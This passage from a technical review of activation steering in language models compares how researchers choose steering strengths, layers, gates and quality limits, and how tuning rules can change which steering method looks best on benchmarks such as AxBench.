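Da Silva and colleagues also tested task vectors, which replace an activation with one taken from a prompt that has five worked examples. The 11 tasks covered antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages. The team compared each model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows the percentage of model–task combinations in which steering reached a given share of that five-example accuracy.

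| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, after a search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

All three rows use the best layer for each combination. The default function vectors use a strength of 1 and one of two head counts, based on the study that introduced the method. The search covered eight strengths from 0.5 to 64 and up to eight head counts from 2 to 1,024. It raised the share of combinations within 10% of the yardstick from 20% to 52%, which means that many of the apparent failures were due to the default settings.

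Even after the search, 24% of combinations didn't reach half the yardstick. That figure is probably too low, because the search favours settings that score well by chance. In a model with 32 layers, it could try about 2,000 combinations of settings on a test set of 50 word pairs and keep the highest score.

A default number of heads can suit the model it was developed on and few others. In GPT-J, which the original study examined closely, a function vector for capital cities came close to its best performance with 2 of the model's 448 heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for the same task had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512.

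Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, attention type and several other features, but found no clear pattern that would predict these differences. Post-training, such as instruction tuning, helped function vectors on average but made task vectors less effective. A model and its instruction-tuned version may therefore need different settings.

Strength ranges for other methods also differ widely between models. When Dalili and colleagues compared their method, COBRAS, with earlier ones, they followed the ODESteer experiments and tried strengths of 20 to 23 on Falcon 7B, 3 to 4 on Mistral 7B, 4 to 6 on Llama 3.1 8B and 13 to 16 on Qwen 2.5 7B, plus a strength of 1 on each. The four ranges overlap only at 4, although the models are similar in size. The ranges show which strengths the experimenters thought worth trying on each model. They don't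 show which strengths worked best or how much a wrong choice would reduce performance.

Feng and colleagues' best values of α also seem to differ between models. They list three values for each task, apparently one for each of their three main models. For SVAMP, another set of maths word problems, these are 8, 100 and 10.

### Layers

Cui and Chen preferred layer 14 on almost all their tasks and models, whereas Da Silva and colleagues found that the best layer varied widely between tasks and between models. The choice of models probably explains some of the disagreement. All three of Cui and Chen's models have 32 layers and 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two share the Llama 3.1 architecture. Because the models are so similar, their agreement is weak evidence about a model with 80 layers.

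The vectors also carry different information. Cui and Chen's come from comparing right and wrong answers to a question, while function vectors specify which task the model should do. There is no reason to expect both to be most useful at the same depth.

An edit can work poorly if it is applied at the wrong layer. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average over all layers, so a layer picked at random would usually give a bad result. This also weakens any conclusion drawn from one layer. Bas and Novak edited only layer 15, and they acknowledge that some of the behaviours they couldn't steer might respond at another layer.

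### Prompts and other inputs

The best layer can change even when the model and the task stay the same. In one 2026 experiment, rewording the input shifted it by up to 17 layers, which is more than half the depth of a 32-layer model. A layer chosen with a single prompt template may work best only for that template.

Strength has the same problem, because inputs differ in how much steering they need. COBRAS allows for this by reducing the edit when an activation already points in the desired direction. When Dalili and colleagues removed this adjustment on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 63.6% to 34.3%. Removing it also made the average edit larger, so they ran a second test with the overall strength lowered to match the original average. The score recovered only to 50.4%. Adjusting the strength for each input therefore raised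 the score by about 13 points at the same average edit size.

The damage can be far greater when the steered model is given a different kind of question. Dalili and colleagues fitted four steering methods on TruthfulQA, then tested the steered Llama model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The table shows scores in percent. The last two columns show the same methods with a gate added. The gate measures how far a prompt's activation is from the examples used to build the edit, and weakens the edit for distant prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds a difference of means, and SphericalSteer rotates the activation without changing its length.

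| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, with gate | GSM8K, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | – | – |
| CAA | 61.0 | 15.8 | 58.6 | 48.9 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 | 20.4 | 58.2 | 49.5 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 | 1.0 | 61.7 | 47.3 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 1.3 | 63.6 | 47.7 |

Every method improved truthfulness, but every method without a gate badly damaged the model's maths performance. The GSM8K prompts, unlike the TruthfulQA prompts, included five worked examples, so the change of format may have contributed to the damage along with the change of subject. MMLU scores fell only from 61.6% to about 60% with CAA and ODESteer, but to 45.5% with SphericalSteer and 48.5% with COBRAS.

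The gate restored nearly all the lost accuracy but lowered truthfulness by 2 to 5 points. It also needs its own setting, a cutoff for how far away a prompt can be before the gate halves the edit. The cutoff is a percentile of the distances between the examples used to create the edit. In a run with COBRAS on Llama, moving the cutoff from the 98th percentile to the 99.5th raised the TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2% but cut the GSM8K score from 47.5% to 11.6%.

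On Mistral 7B, the same change raised the TruthfulQA score from 42.7% to 59.5% and left GSM8K at about 36%. The 98th percentile cutoff therefore works well for Llama but blocks most of the useful steering on Mistral. A gate makes an edit safer on unfamiliar inputs, but its cutoff may need tuning for each model.

Some steering vectors still help when the question format changes. Cui and Chen built their vectors from multiple-choice questions, then removed the answer options from the ten bias tasks and had GPT-4o grade the free-form answers. Accuracy was lower than with the options, but the steered models did better than the unsteered ones on all ten tasks.

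### Relative strength

Some of the variation between models and layers comes from differences in activation length. Relative strength, ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖, accounts for this. For an added vector it equals |α|‖v‖ / ‖h‖, so an edit of length 10 has a relative strength of 0.5 when the activation has length 20, but only 0.05 when it has length 200.

This ratio matters because the next layer normalises its input, so its output depends mainly on the input's direction. If the edit is at right angles to the activation, it turns the activation by about 27 degrees in the first case and about 3 in the second. An experimenter who tested α = 5 in both models, with a vector of length 2, might conclude that the second model is hard to steer. But the second model would need α = 50 for a comparable edit.

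To carry a setting from one model to another, one can keep the relative strength ρ and solve for the steering strength:

α = ρ‖h‖ / ‖v‖

The activation length and the vector length both have to come from the new model, at the layer where the edit will go. For example, if ρ is 0.5, the activations have length 200 and the vector has length 4, then α = 0.5 × 200 / 4 = 25.

The formula uses a typical value of ‖h‖, which is only useful if lengths don't vary much within a layer. Dalili and colleagues measured these lengths on 5,918 question-answer pairs. After the first three layers, the standard deviation was at most 8.5% of the average in any layer of their four main models, and at most 14.6% when they added four more. One average per layer is therefore a reasonable estimate, at least for the last token of a text, the only position they measured. A single average for the whole model would be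 less useful. Feng and colleagues note that activations tend to grow with depth, so a fixed α usually becomes a weaker edit at later layers.

In the Eiffel Tower Llama experiment, which steered a Llama model towards talking about the Eiffel Tower, the useful strength was about half the typical length of an activation. This result comes from one concept in one model, so a relative strength of 0.5 is a starting point for tuning rather than a value that holds across language models.

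COBRAS, which keeps the activation's length fixed, provides a rough check on how much normalising helps. Its strength T sets how far the activation moves towards the desired direction, as a fraction of the starting angle between them. Without a gate, TruthfulQA scores peaked at a T of about 0.6 for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral and 0.4 for Qwen, while Falcon had no clear peak. These values differ by less than a factor of two, whereas the ranges that Dalili and colleagues searched for the earlier methods on the same three models ran from 3 to 16. The comparison is imperfect because the methods differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with part of the original spread coming from units.

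The best value for a normalised setting can still depend on the task. When Dalili and colleagues used COBRAS to make answers more helpful instead of more truthful, a moderate T improved Llama, but Mistral and Qwen got worse as T increased. The values that worked best for truthfulness in those two models would have worked poorly for helpfulness.

### What normalising cannot fix

Rescaling a vector changes its strength but can't separate a useful concept from a harmful one mixed in with it. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this on BoolQ by editing one attention head of Llama 2 7B, first as a whole and then one coordinate at a time. The better of two whole-head methods raised accuracy from the unsteered model's 70.5% to 73.7%. Editing a single coordinate lowered accuracy for some coordinates and raised it for others, to 74.5% for the best one.

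That result is the highest among the 32 coordinates Feng and colleagues tried in this head, and it beats the whole-head method by less than one point, so it could be luck. The more important finding is that the head contains both helpful and harmful coordinates, which no choice of α for the whole head would have separated. When they edited four helpful coordinates together, accuracy rose further, and adding two harmful ones lowered it again.

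Some behaviours don't respond at any strength. Tan and colleagues (2024), whose work Bas and Novak discuss, tried difference-of-means vectors at every layer and at a range of strengths, and found many behaviours they couldn't steer. Da Silva and colleagues likewise report models in which function or task vectors had no useful effect at any layer.

Missing knowledge may be one reason steering fails. Bas and Novak's vectors for public figures scored 51.4 on average, against 89.1 when they told the same model whom to imitate. They suggest that a vector can shift the manner of an answer, such as how anxious or flattering it is, but can't supply facts about Marie Curie's life that the prompt hasn't elicited. This fits Cui and Chen's results on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, where a full search over layers and strengths produced little or no consistent gain in two of the three models.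 However, this explanation is a hypothesis, and Bas and Novak didn't test it by looking inside the model.

Adding a steering vector can also produce the opposite of the intended behaviour, as Tan and colleagues found for some concepts. For these concepts, a larger α makes the result worse, and so does a correctly normalised α.

A vector can raise the average score while lowering the score on some inputs, and increasing its strength can make those losses larger. Suppose a vector at α = 1 raises the target score by 2 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 2 points on 30, for an average gain of 0.8. If the response is proportional, doubling α doubles the average gain to 1.6, so the higher strength would look better in a sweep. It would also double the loss on the 30 prompts, from 2 points to 4.

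## How should the range and the final value be chosen?

A workable procedure is to find the strength at which a model's output breaks down, search below it, and keep the setting that has the greatest effect while still meeting a quality limit. The search can be small. With 100 tuning examples, Feng and colleagues got about 94% of the improvement of a full search. The quality limit needs more thought, because loosening or tightening it can change the chosen strength severalfold.

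### Finding the upper end of the range

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a two-step rule based on their theory. The first step finds α★, the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates. The second step searches between 0 and α★ for the strength that makes the concept most common while keeping quality within a budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

The theory predicts two signs of degeneration: the probability concentrates on a few tokens, or the output stops depending on the prompt. Both take little compute to check because they need only next-token probabilities. For the first, an experimenter can add up the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, average the sum over many prompts, and watch for a jump towards 1. For the second, they can run two unrelated prompts and measure the total variation distance between the next-token distributions. This distance is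 usually large without steering and falls towards 0 as the vector's effect overwhelms that of the prompts. Reading some of the text still helps, since it can contain invented facts even when the next-token probabilities look normal.

Doubling the strength at each run finds α★ quickly. If the text is fine at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 but falls into loops at 8, six runs have shown that α★ lies between 4 and 8. The starting point can be a typical relative strength from an earlier experiment. Finding α★ first also avoids wasted runs. When Braun and colleagues steered the readability of summaries, fluency was down by more than half at four of their eleven strengths (±2 and ±5).

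A multiple-choice test produces no text to read for signs of degradation, so it has to be detected another way. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, measured sycophancy by how much a model preferred the one of two answers that matched the user's opinion. They flagged a setting as degraded when the model chose the sycophantic answer about half the time and its average preference was close to what random vectors produced.

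### Spacing, zero and the edges

When the right order of magnitude is unknown, each value tested should be a fixed multiple of the one before. For example, eight values that double from 0.25 reach 32. Eight evenly spaced values over the same range would go from 0.25 straight to about 4.8, skipping the region around 1, where Cui and Chen found the best strength on nearly all their tasks.

Kelkar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 27B on a roughly logarithmic grid, with strengths of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 in both directions, plus zero. For Qwen 3 32B, whose activations have smaller norms at the steered layer, they divided every value by ten. They set these ranges by watching where each model began to degrade, which is the first step of the two-step rule.

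Negative values belong in the grid when the sign of the effect is uncertain. Kelkar and colleagues steered with vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had extracted without sycophancy in mind. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy on both models, but Gemma had to be steered towards the role and Qwen away from it. A grid of only positive values would have missed the effect on Qwen.

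Every grid should include a strength of zero, which supplies the baseline for any quality limit. It tests the code too, because an edit of strength zero should reproduce the unedited model exactly. Researchers can also find that leaving the model unsteered works better than any nonzero strength on the grid.

Once the order of magnitude is clear, even spacing works well. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, tried ten strengths: 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, then steps of 0.5 up to 4. Their method, LocUS, steers a small share of a model's attention heads. In each of these heads, it keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along directions for words linked to the target, such as "stupid" for toxicity.

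They could use the same ten values for every variant because they first rescaled each variant to match the total length of an ordinary difference-of-means edit. In their main comparison of variants, the chosen strengths ran from 0.5 to 4. Without rescaling, the equivalent multipliers would have run from 1.1 to 1,047, requiring a far wider grid.

If the best value is at the edge of the grid, the range may be too narrow. When Tallini and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Mistral 7B, the selected value for all four variants of their method was 4, the highest in the grid. All four were still within the quality limits at that value, with perplexity at most 8.7 against a limit of about 14.4, and MMLU scores had barely changed. The full method lowered the sycophancy score from 66.5 to 52.0, and a value above 4 might have lowered it further.

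Widening the range is safe only if a separate check rejects broken models. For the Pacifist role on Qwen, Kelkar and colleagues' procedure also chose the top value, 500, at which the model repeated "the truth that is the truth" over and over. A higher strength would only have made the repetition worse.

### Gradient edits

A gradient edit has more settings, and the order in which the experimenter fixes them matters. The experimenter first chooses the norm, since a budget ε has no meaning without one, and then picks a single budget, say ε = 0.1. At that budget, the experimenter doubles the number of steps K until the result stops changing, and only then tries other budgets.

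The step size η has to shrink as the number of steps K grows, because otherwise the effect of more steps can't be separated from the effect of more total movement. For sign-based steps, a simple choice is η = 2ε/K, which lets each coordinate move up to twice the budget in total, enough to reach the limit and come back. At ε = 0.1, this gives steps of 0.02 for K = 10, 0.01 for K = 20 and 0.005 for K = 40. If completeness and selectivity at 20 steps match those at 40 to within noise, 20 steps are enough.

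Those scores should come from a validation probe. If completeness falls as K grows, the edit is probably overfitting to the guiding probe, and the remedy is to use fewer steps.

To save time, one can run the step test only at the largest budget of interest and use the same K for the smaller budgets. The activation moves furthest at the largest budget, so the gradient can change direction the most there. A small K may be enough. In tests of FLAS and COBRAS, most of the benefit came within three steps, although neither method uses this kind of budget.

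Perturbation budgets can follow the same pattern as steering strengths. Eleven budgets, each double the last, would cover the range that Canby and colleagues covered with 29, and leave time for a finer search around the best one.

### Choosing by effect alone

The simplest selection rule is to choose the setting with the greatest effect. Kelkar and colleagues applied this rule carefully, comparing each vector's effect with the average effect of ten random vectors at the same strength, then choosing the strength at which the gap was largest in the expected direction. The comparison matters because any large disturbance can change behaviour. At a strength of 200, random vectors reduced Qwen's preference for the sycophantic answer by 0.76 on average, while the three successful role vectors reduced it by 1.70 to 2.27.

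Their rule ignored output quality, however, and so it chose 500 for the Pacifist vector. In a separate test, the model steered at that setting gave repetitive non-answers to all 16 simple factual claims. Kelkar and colleagues left this vector out of their main results, but someone who applied the rule without reading the output would have kept it.

The choice of effect measure matters too. Strengths were selected by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. On that measure, the Judge vector had 86% of the effect of a vector built specifically for sycophancy, but it reduced the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the purpose-built vector. If the aim is to change which answer the model gives, the score used to choose the strength should measure that directly.

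### Adding a quality limit

Tallini and colleagues chose the strength with the greatest effect among those that met two limits. The steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text could be at most twice the original, and its MMLU score had to be at least 99% of the original. They applied these limits on validation data, then reported results on separate test data at only the chosen strength.

The rule tends to select a setting that causes nearly as much loss as it permits. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, LocUS reduced the sycophancy score from 57.0 to 14.9 and left the MMLU score almost unchanged, but perplexity rose from 10.7 to 20.4, close to the limit of 21.4. The result therefore depends as much on the chosen limit as on the steering method.

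*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) uses very different limits, comparing methods at a perplexity increase of at most 5% and an MMLU loss of at most 3%. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so doubling it adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the cross-entropy, about 14 times the ln 1.05 ≈ 0.049 added by a 5% increase. If the rise in cross-entropy grows with α², as in the square law for weak steering, a limit of doubled perplexity permits about √14 ≈ 3.7 times the strength that a 5% limit does. The law is only accurate for small α, so the true ratio will differ.

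A coarse grid of strengths can make a limit stricter than intended. When Tallini and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards negative film reviews, the full version of LocUS left 11.9% of the continuations positive, while a version that only selected heads left 7.0%. They found that the full version was limited to a strength of 1.5 because the next strength on the grid, 2, failed the perplexity limit. A strength in between might have met the limit and left fewer positive continuations.

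A setting that only just passes on tuning data may fail on new data. When the full method steered the DeepSeek model on the same film-review task, the model scored 0.477 on the MMLU test questions, compared with 0.483 without steering. That is 98.8% of the original score, slightly below the 99% minimum that the setting had met on the validation questions. Choosing a setting that clears the minimum by a small margin would guard against this.

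A limit on one measure also does not protect the others. The honesty vector of Herbster and colleagues stayed within a coherence limit but lowered the MMLU score, and Izawa and colleagues saw the reverse. Setting separate limits on generated text and on the model's other abilities is therefore safer.

### When the rules disagree

Two other rules make the choice more cautious. The first is to judge each setting by a low quantile of its scores across datasets instead of its average. The second is to choose a setting on a broad plateau over one at an isolated peak, because a setting's high score is less likely to be due to chance if its neighbours also do well.

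The table shows an invented sweep in which the rules lead to different choices. The target scores run from 0 to 100, and the last two columns give perplexity and MMLU as multiples of their values without steering.

| α | Scores on datasets A, B, C, D, E | Mean | Second lowest | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 18, 21, 24, 27, 30 | 24 | 21 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
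| 1 | 40, 46, 50, 55, 59 | 50 | 46 | 1.02 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 41, 48, 56, 60, 65 | 54 | 48 | 1.08 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 30, 38, 58, 66, 73 | 53 | 38 | 1.30 | 0.995 |
| 8 | 22, 35, 70, 82, 91 | 60 | 35 | 1.90 | 0.991 |
| 16 | 60, 66, 70, 77, 82 | 71 | 66 | 4.20 | 0.930 |

The mean effect is greatest at α = 16, but perplexity there has more than quadrupled and the high scores may come from repeated keywords. The LocUS limits rule out α = 16, which leaves α = 8 with the highest mean effect.

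Suppose the plateau rule scores each setting by the lowest mean among itself and its two neighbours, counting a neighbour that fails the limits as 0. Then α = 2 scores 50, α = 4 scores 53, and α = 8 scores 0 because the model breaks at a neighbouring setting. The rule therefore picks α = 4.

The low-quantile rule picks α = 2, where the second-lowest dataset score is 48. At α = 8 that score is only 35, because the higher mean there comes from large gains on three datasets and losses on the other two. The rule still needs the quality limits, because without them it would pick α = 16, since output made up only of keywords scores well on every dataset.

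The choice also depends on where the limit is set. A maximum perplexity of 1.5 times the original would move the quality-limit choice from 8 to 2, and a maximum of 1.05 times would move it to 1.

If the edit will only be applied to text like that in datasets C, D and E, 8 is a reasonable choice. For unfamiliar inputs, 2 looks better. Its mean is 6 points lower, but it reduces fluency only slightly and helps on every dataset. In causal probing, a table like this should report completeness and selectivity, not changes in behaviour.

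### How much tuning data is enough?

To test how well AUSteer works with a small tuning set, Feng and colleagues used 100 examples to search over the strength and number of coordinates on Llama 2 7B, then compared the result with that of a full search. They recommend 50 to 100 examples when computing time is limited.

| Search | Average accuracy on five tasks | Detoxification score | Gain in preference win rate |
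|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.0 | – | – |
| 100 examples | 61.0 | 88.5 | 22.0 |
| Full search | 61.3 | 89.2 | 22.0 |

The small search on COPA, the test of cause and effect, took about five minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

With 100 examples, the standard error for a score near 60% is about 5 percentage points, although comparisons between settings on the same examples are less noisy. Despite this noise, 100 examples were probably enough because AUSteer's response curve has a broad peak, so a search that misses the best setting loses very little accuracy. A method with a narrow peak would need more data. The test also covers only one method on one model, so 100 examples is a reasonable starting point but may not be enough for others.

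### Locking a value across random splits

With little data, the chosen value can depend on which examples are in the tuning set. Kelkar and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating the selection. They randomly split 300 questions, each shown with the answers in both orders, into a tuning half and a test half. They selected a strength on each of five tuning halves, took the value selected most often, and used it unchanged on three test halves.

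The spread of the five choices indicates how well the tuning data determine the strength. If four splits give 2,000 and one gives 1,000, the response curve is probably flat between those values. If the choices are scattered from 500 to 5,000, the tuning data aren't enough to determine the strength, and more data would help more than a finer grid.

They drew each split afresh from the same 300 questions, so between 18 and 22 of the 150 questions in each test half had also appeared in a tuning half from another split. Setting the test questions aside before making any tuning splits would have avoided this overlap. Because they fixed the strength, the differences between their three test results also don't include the uncertainty from choosing it.

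### Scaling the strength with a gate

Because the best strength varies from prompt to prompt, a single value has to be a compromise. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, reduces the edit on inputs that don't need it. It multiplies the edit by a gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that the method computes separately for each token at each layer:

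ĥ = (1 − g) h + g T(h), with g = sigmoid(θ · h + b)

Here T(h) is the activation that another steering method would produce at full strength. If that method adds αv, the formula simplifies to ĥ = h + gαv. With α = 2, a token with g = 0.95 receives 1.9v, and a token with g = 0.05 receives 0.1v.

The gate is a linear probe trained to tell unwanted text from neutral text. For toxicity, the team trained it on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, using each sentence's average activation because they had no labels for individual words. They first reduced each activation to five numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most.

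The table shows the percentage of toxic completions for each method at its best strength within the limits of 5% on perplexity and 3% on MMLU. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) are the fixed-strength methods. The last three rows show other methods that adapt to the input. CAST switches the edit on or off, MERA scales it by the distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation intended to leave harmless inputs unchanged.

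| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA, fixed | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI, fixed | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

DSAS lowered toxicity by a further 23% to 55% for both fixed methods on all three models. The team chose each strength using the same toxicity score it reports, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is, but the team's curves show the same advantage over the full range of strengths. DSAS probably does better because its gate leaves neutral text alone, which allows a larger α within the same limits.

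DSAS still requires choosing α. It worked better with values above 1, even when combined with a method for which 1 is meant to be full strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute this to the use of sentence averages. A toxic sentence also contains many ordinary words, so its average is closer to neutral text than its toxic words are. In Gemma 2 2B, toxic and non-toxic tokens were about 2.84 times as far apart as the sentence averages.

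The method also adds new settings: the neutral examples, the number of principal components and a probe accuracy threshold below which a layer is not steered. Using more than five components made little difference. The team used no threshold for toxicity, but required 75% accuracy when steering text away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content. They also tested a version without a threshold, which multiplies the gate by 2A − 1, where A is the probe's accuracy, so a layer at 75% accuracy receives half the edit. This version gave nearly the same tradeoff but required a larger α.

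### Learning the strength from examples

Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), from Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, replaces the strength with a function of the activation:

ĥ = h + (c · h + b) v

The direction v has length 1 and stays fixed. Training sets a separate vector c and number b for each layer. If c is zero, the formula becomes ordinary steering with one strength per layer. Otherwise the strength varies from token to token and can be negative.

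CLAS learns c and b from prompts paired with reference answers, such as a maths problem and a worked solution. Training adjusts c and b so that the steered model assigns the reference answer a high probability, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Steering that is too strong makes a fluent answer less likely, so this objective partly limits the loss of quality on the training task.

Hsu and colleagues compared it with a fixed strength on 11 tasks, including step-by-step maths, translation, positive sentiment and refusing harmful requests. They used ten training examples per task to set the strengths and 50 test prompts to score the results. The table shows average accuracy in percent when all the methods used the same directions.

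| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| DSAS | 67.7 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 49.0 |
| CLAS | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |

CLAS's gains over a fixed strength came mostly from complex tasks. Averaged over the four models, accuracy on step-by-step maths was 76% with CLAS and 42% with a fixed strength. On positive sentiment the two were nearly equal, at 87.5% and 86%, and on ornate vocabulary the fixed strength did better. With difference-of-means directions, CLAS was still ahead on every model, though by only 1.6 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

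Tuning CLAS was also 20 to 49 times faster than running a grid search. On Llama 3.1 8B, the grid search took about 65 minutes per task because it has to generate and grade text at every strength. CLAS took just over three minutes because it learns from existing text.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to fixed steering, which uses one strength for all layers, while CLAS can also use a different strength at each layer. The grid search for the fixed strength is also noisy, because with ten prompts one more correct answer changes accuracy by 10 points. Part of the gap could come from a poorly chosen fixed strength. On Qwen, simply asking for the behaviour averaged 86.8% and CLAS averaged 86.3%, excluding a jailbreak task on which prompting failed.

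CLAS can steer parts of the same output in different directions, which a fixed strength cannot do. Hsu and colleagues asked models to return two rewritten versions of a document in one structured output, and steered the first towards negative sentiment and the second towards positive. CLAS changed both versions as intended and copied the original document almost perfectly into a third field. Large fixed strengths broke the output format.

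But CLAS's flexibility makes its results harder to interpret. For Llama 3.1 8B, c and b contain about 131,000 learned numbers, while ordinary steering has one. With random directions, CLAS still averaged 72.4% on Qwen, more than the 65.1% from properly chosen directions at a fixed strength. Success with CLAS is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the intended concept, which matters more in causal probing than in steering.

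The side effects of CLAS varied widely. Steering Llama 3.1 70B to refuse toxic requests lowered its MMLU-based question-answering score by 88 points with CLAS but only 6 with a fixed strength. Steering the same model towards step-by-step maths lowered the score by 6 points with CLAS and 46 with a fixed strength. CLAS removes the search over α, but the user has to supply written answers, decide how long to train, and test other abilities afterwards.

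DSAS improved on fixed strengths in its own paper's tests but performed only about as well as them in those of Hsu and colleagues. The inputs may explain the difference. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured side effects on ordinary text, where a gate can prevent unnecessary edits. Hsu and colleagues tested only prompts that needed steering, so a gate had few unnecessary edits to prevent. A gate is therefore most useful when only some inputs need the edit, while a learned strength is more useful when the required strength changes within a single answer.

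## Can tuning decide which method looks best?

The way methods are tuned can reverse their ranking, even when each method's score at any given setting stays the same. A method that needs a different strength on every task does well if the experimenter tunes each task separately, but badly if all tasks share one strength. A method that is less sensitive to strength may rank below it with separate tuning and above it with a shared strength. Published comparisons of steering methods use both rules, and some test many more settings for one method than for another.

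### One set of scores, two winners

The scores in this table are invented. They show two methods, P and Q, at three strengths on three tasks.

| Task | P, α = 1 | P, α = 2 | P, α = 4 | Q, α = 1 | Q, α = 2 | Q, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Two | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Three | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

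If the strength is tuned separately for each task, P scores 0.9 on all three and beats Q overall by 0.90 to 0.78. If all three tasks must share one strength, α = 2 is best for both methods, and Q beats P by 0.78 to 0.63. P peaks at a different strength on each task, so any shared strength misses its peak on at least two of them.

The difference between a method's two averages is a measure of its sensitivity:

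gap = (average over tasks of the best score on each task) − (best average that any single setting achieves)

The gap is 0.27 for P and 0 for Q. It can't be negative, because someone who tunes each task separately can still pick the common setting for every task.

In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Adkins, Bowling and White proposed the same difference for reinforcement learning. Their tasks were environments whose rewards have different scales, so they normalised the scores before averaging. They concluded that some apparent improvements in learning algorithms may come from heavier reliance on tuning.

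A method with a small gap can still be hard to use. If a method scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 at the three strengths on every task, its gap is 0, yet a user who guesses the strength wrong gets 0.1 instead of 0.9. A method that does nothing at any strength also has a gap of 0. The gap also depends on the grid. If the table included only α = 2, P's gap would be 0 because there would be only one strength to choose.

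### How AxBench chooses strengths

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark for steering. It steers Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters towards 500 concepts while the models answer ordinary instructions. A judge model gives each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, or 0 if any rating is 0. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5.

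Wu and colleagues test each concept with ten instructions and 14 strengths. They use five instructions to choose the strength and the other five to compute the reported score. They multiply each of the 14 values by the largest activation they found for that concept, so the unit of strength also varies by concept.

Averaged over two layers in each model, prompting scored 0.894. The best steering vector tested, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. It is a direction trained both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. A difference of means scored 0.239 and sparse autoencoders 0.165.

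Because the strength is chosen on one set of instructions and scored on another, a lucky choice can't inflate the result. But a method like P would still be scored at its peaks, and the final average would not show that those peaks occur at different strengths. Jin and colleagues make this objection, and they evaluated their own method, FLAS, at one setting (T = 2) for every concept. On concepts that FLAS had not seen in training, it scored 1.015 on the smaller model and 1.113 on the larger. Prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091, and HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept, scored 0.608 and 0.934.

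FLAS therefore used the harder rule while methods such as ReFT-r1 used the easier one, which would make its lead more impressive if everything else were equal. But Jin and colleagues took most of the competing scores from earlier papers, allowed responses of up to 256 tokens rather than the 128 in AxBench, and drew their own sample of unseen concepts because the original list isn't public. On the smaller model, the lead is too big to be explained by sampling, since 95% of random samples of 100 concepts gave an average within 0.038 of the true one. On the larger model, the lead over prompting is only 0.022, which is smaller than that margin.

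The FLAS paper also varied T from 0.5 to 4, and its description of performance as stable over that range is generous. On the smaller model at T = 4, the concept rating rose to 1.33 out of 2, but fluency fell to about 0.85. FLAS still held up much better than ReFT-r1 and a difference of means, both of which collapsed at high strengths.

Many users can tune per concept, which is a good reply to the objection. Someone who wants a model to do one thing can try a few strengths first, so the tuned score is the one that matters to them. Choosing a strength the AxBench way takes 70 responses and 210 ratings. That is manageable for one concept, but not for a service whose users type in a new concept and expect an answer at once. The prompting baseline is also tailored to each concept, because another language model writes a prompt for each one. Holding only the vectors to one fixed setting would therefore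 favour prompting.

### The same methods at one fixed strength

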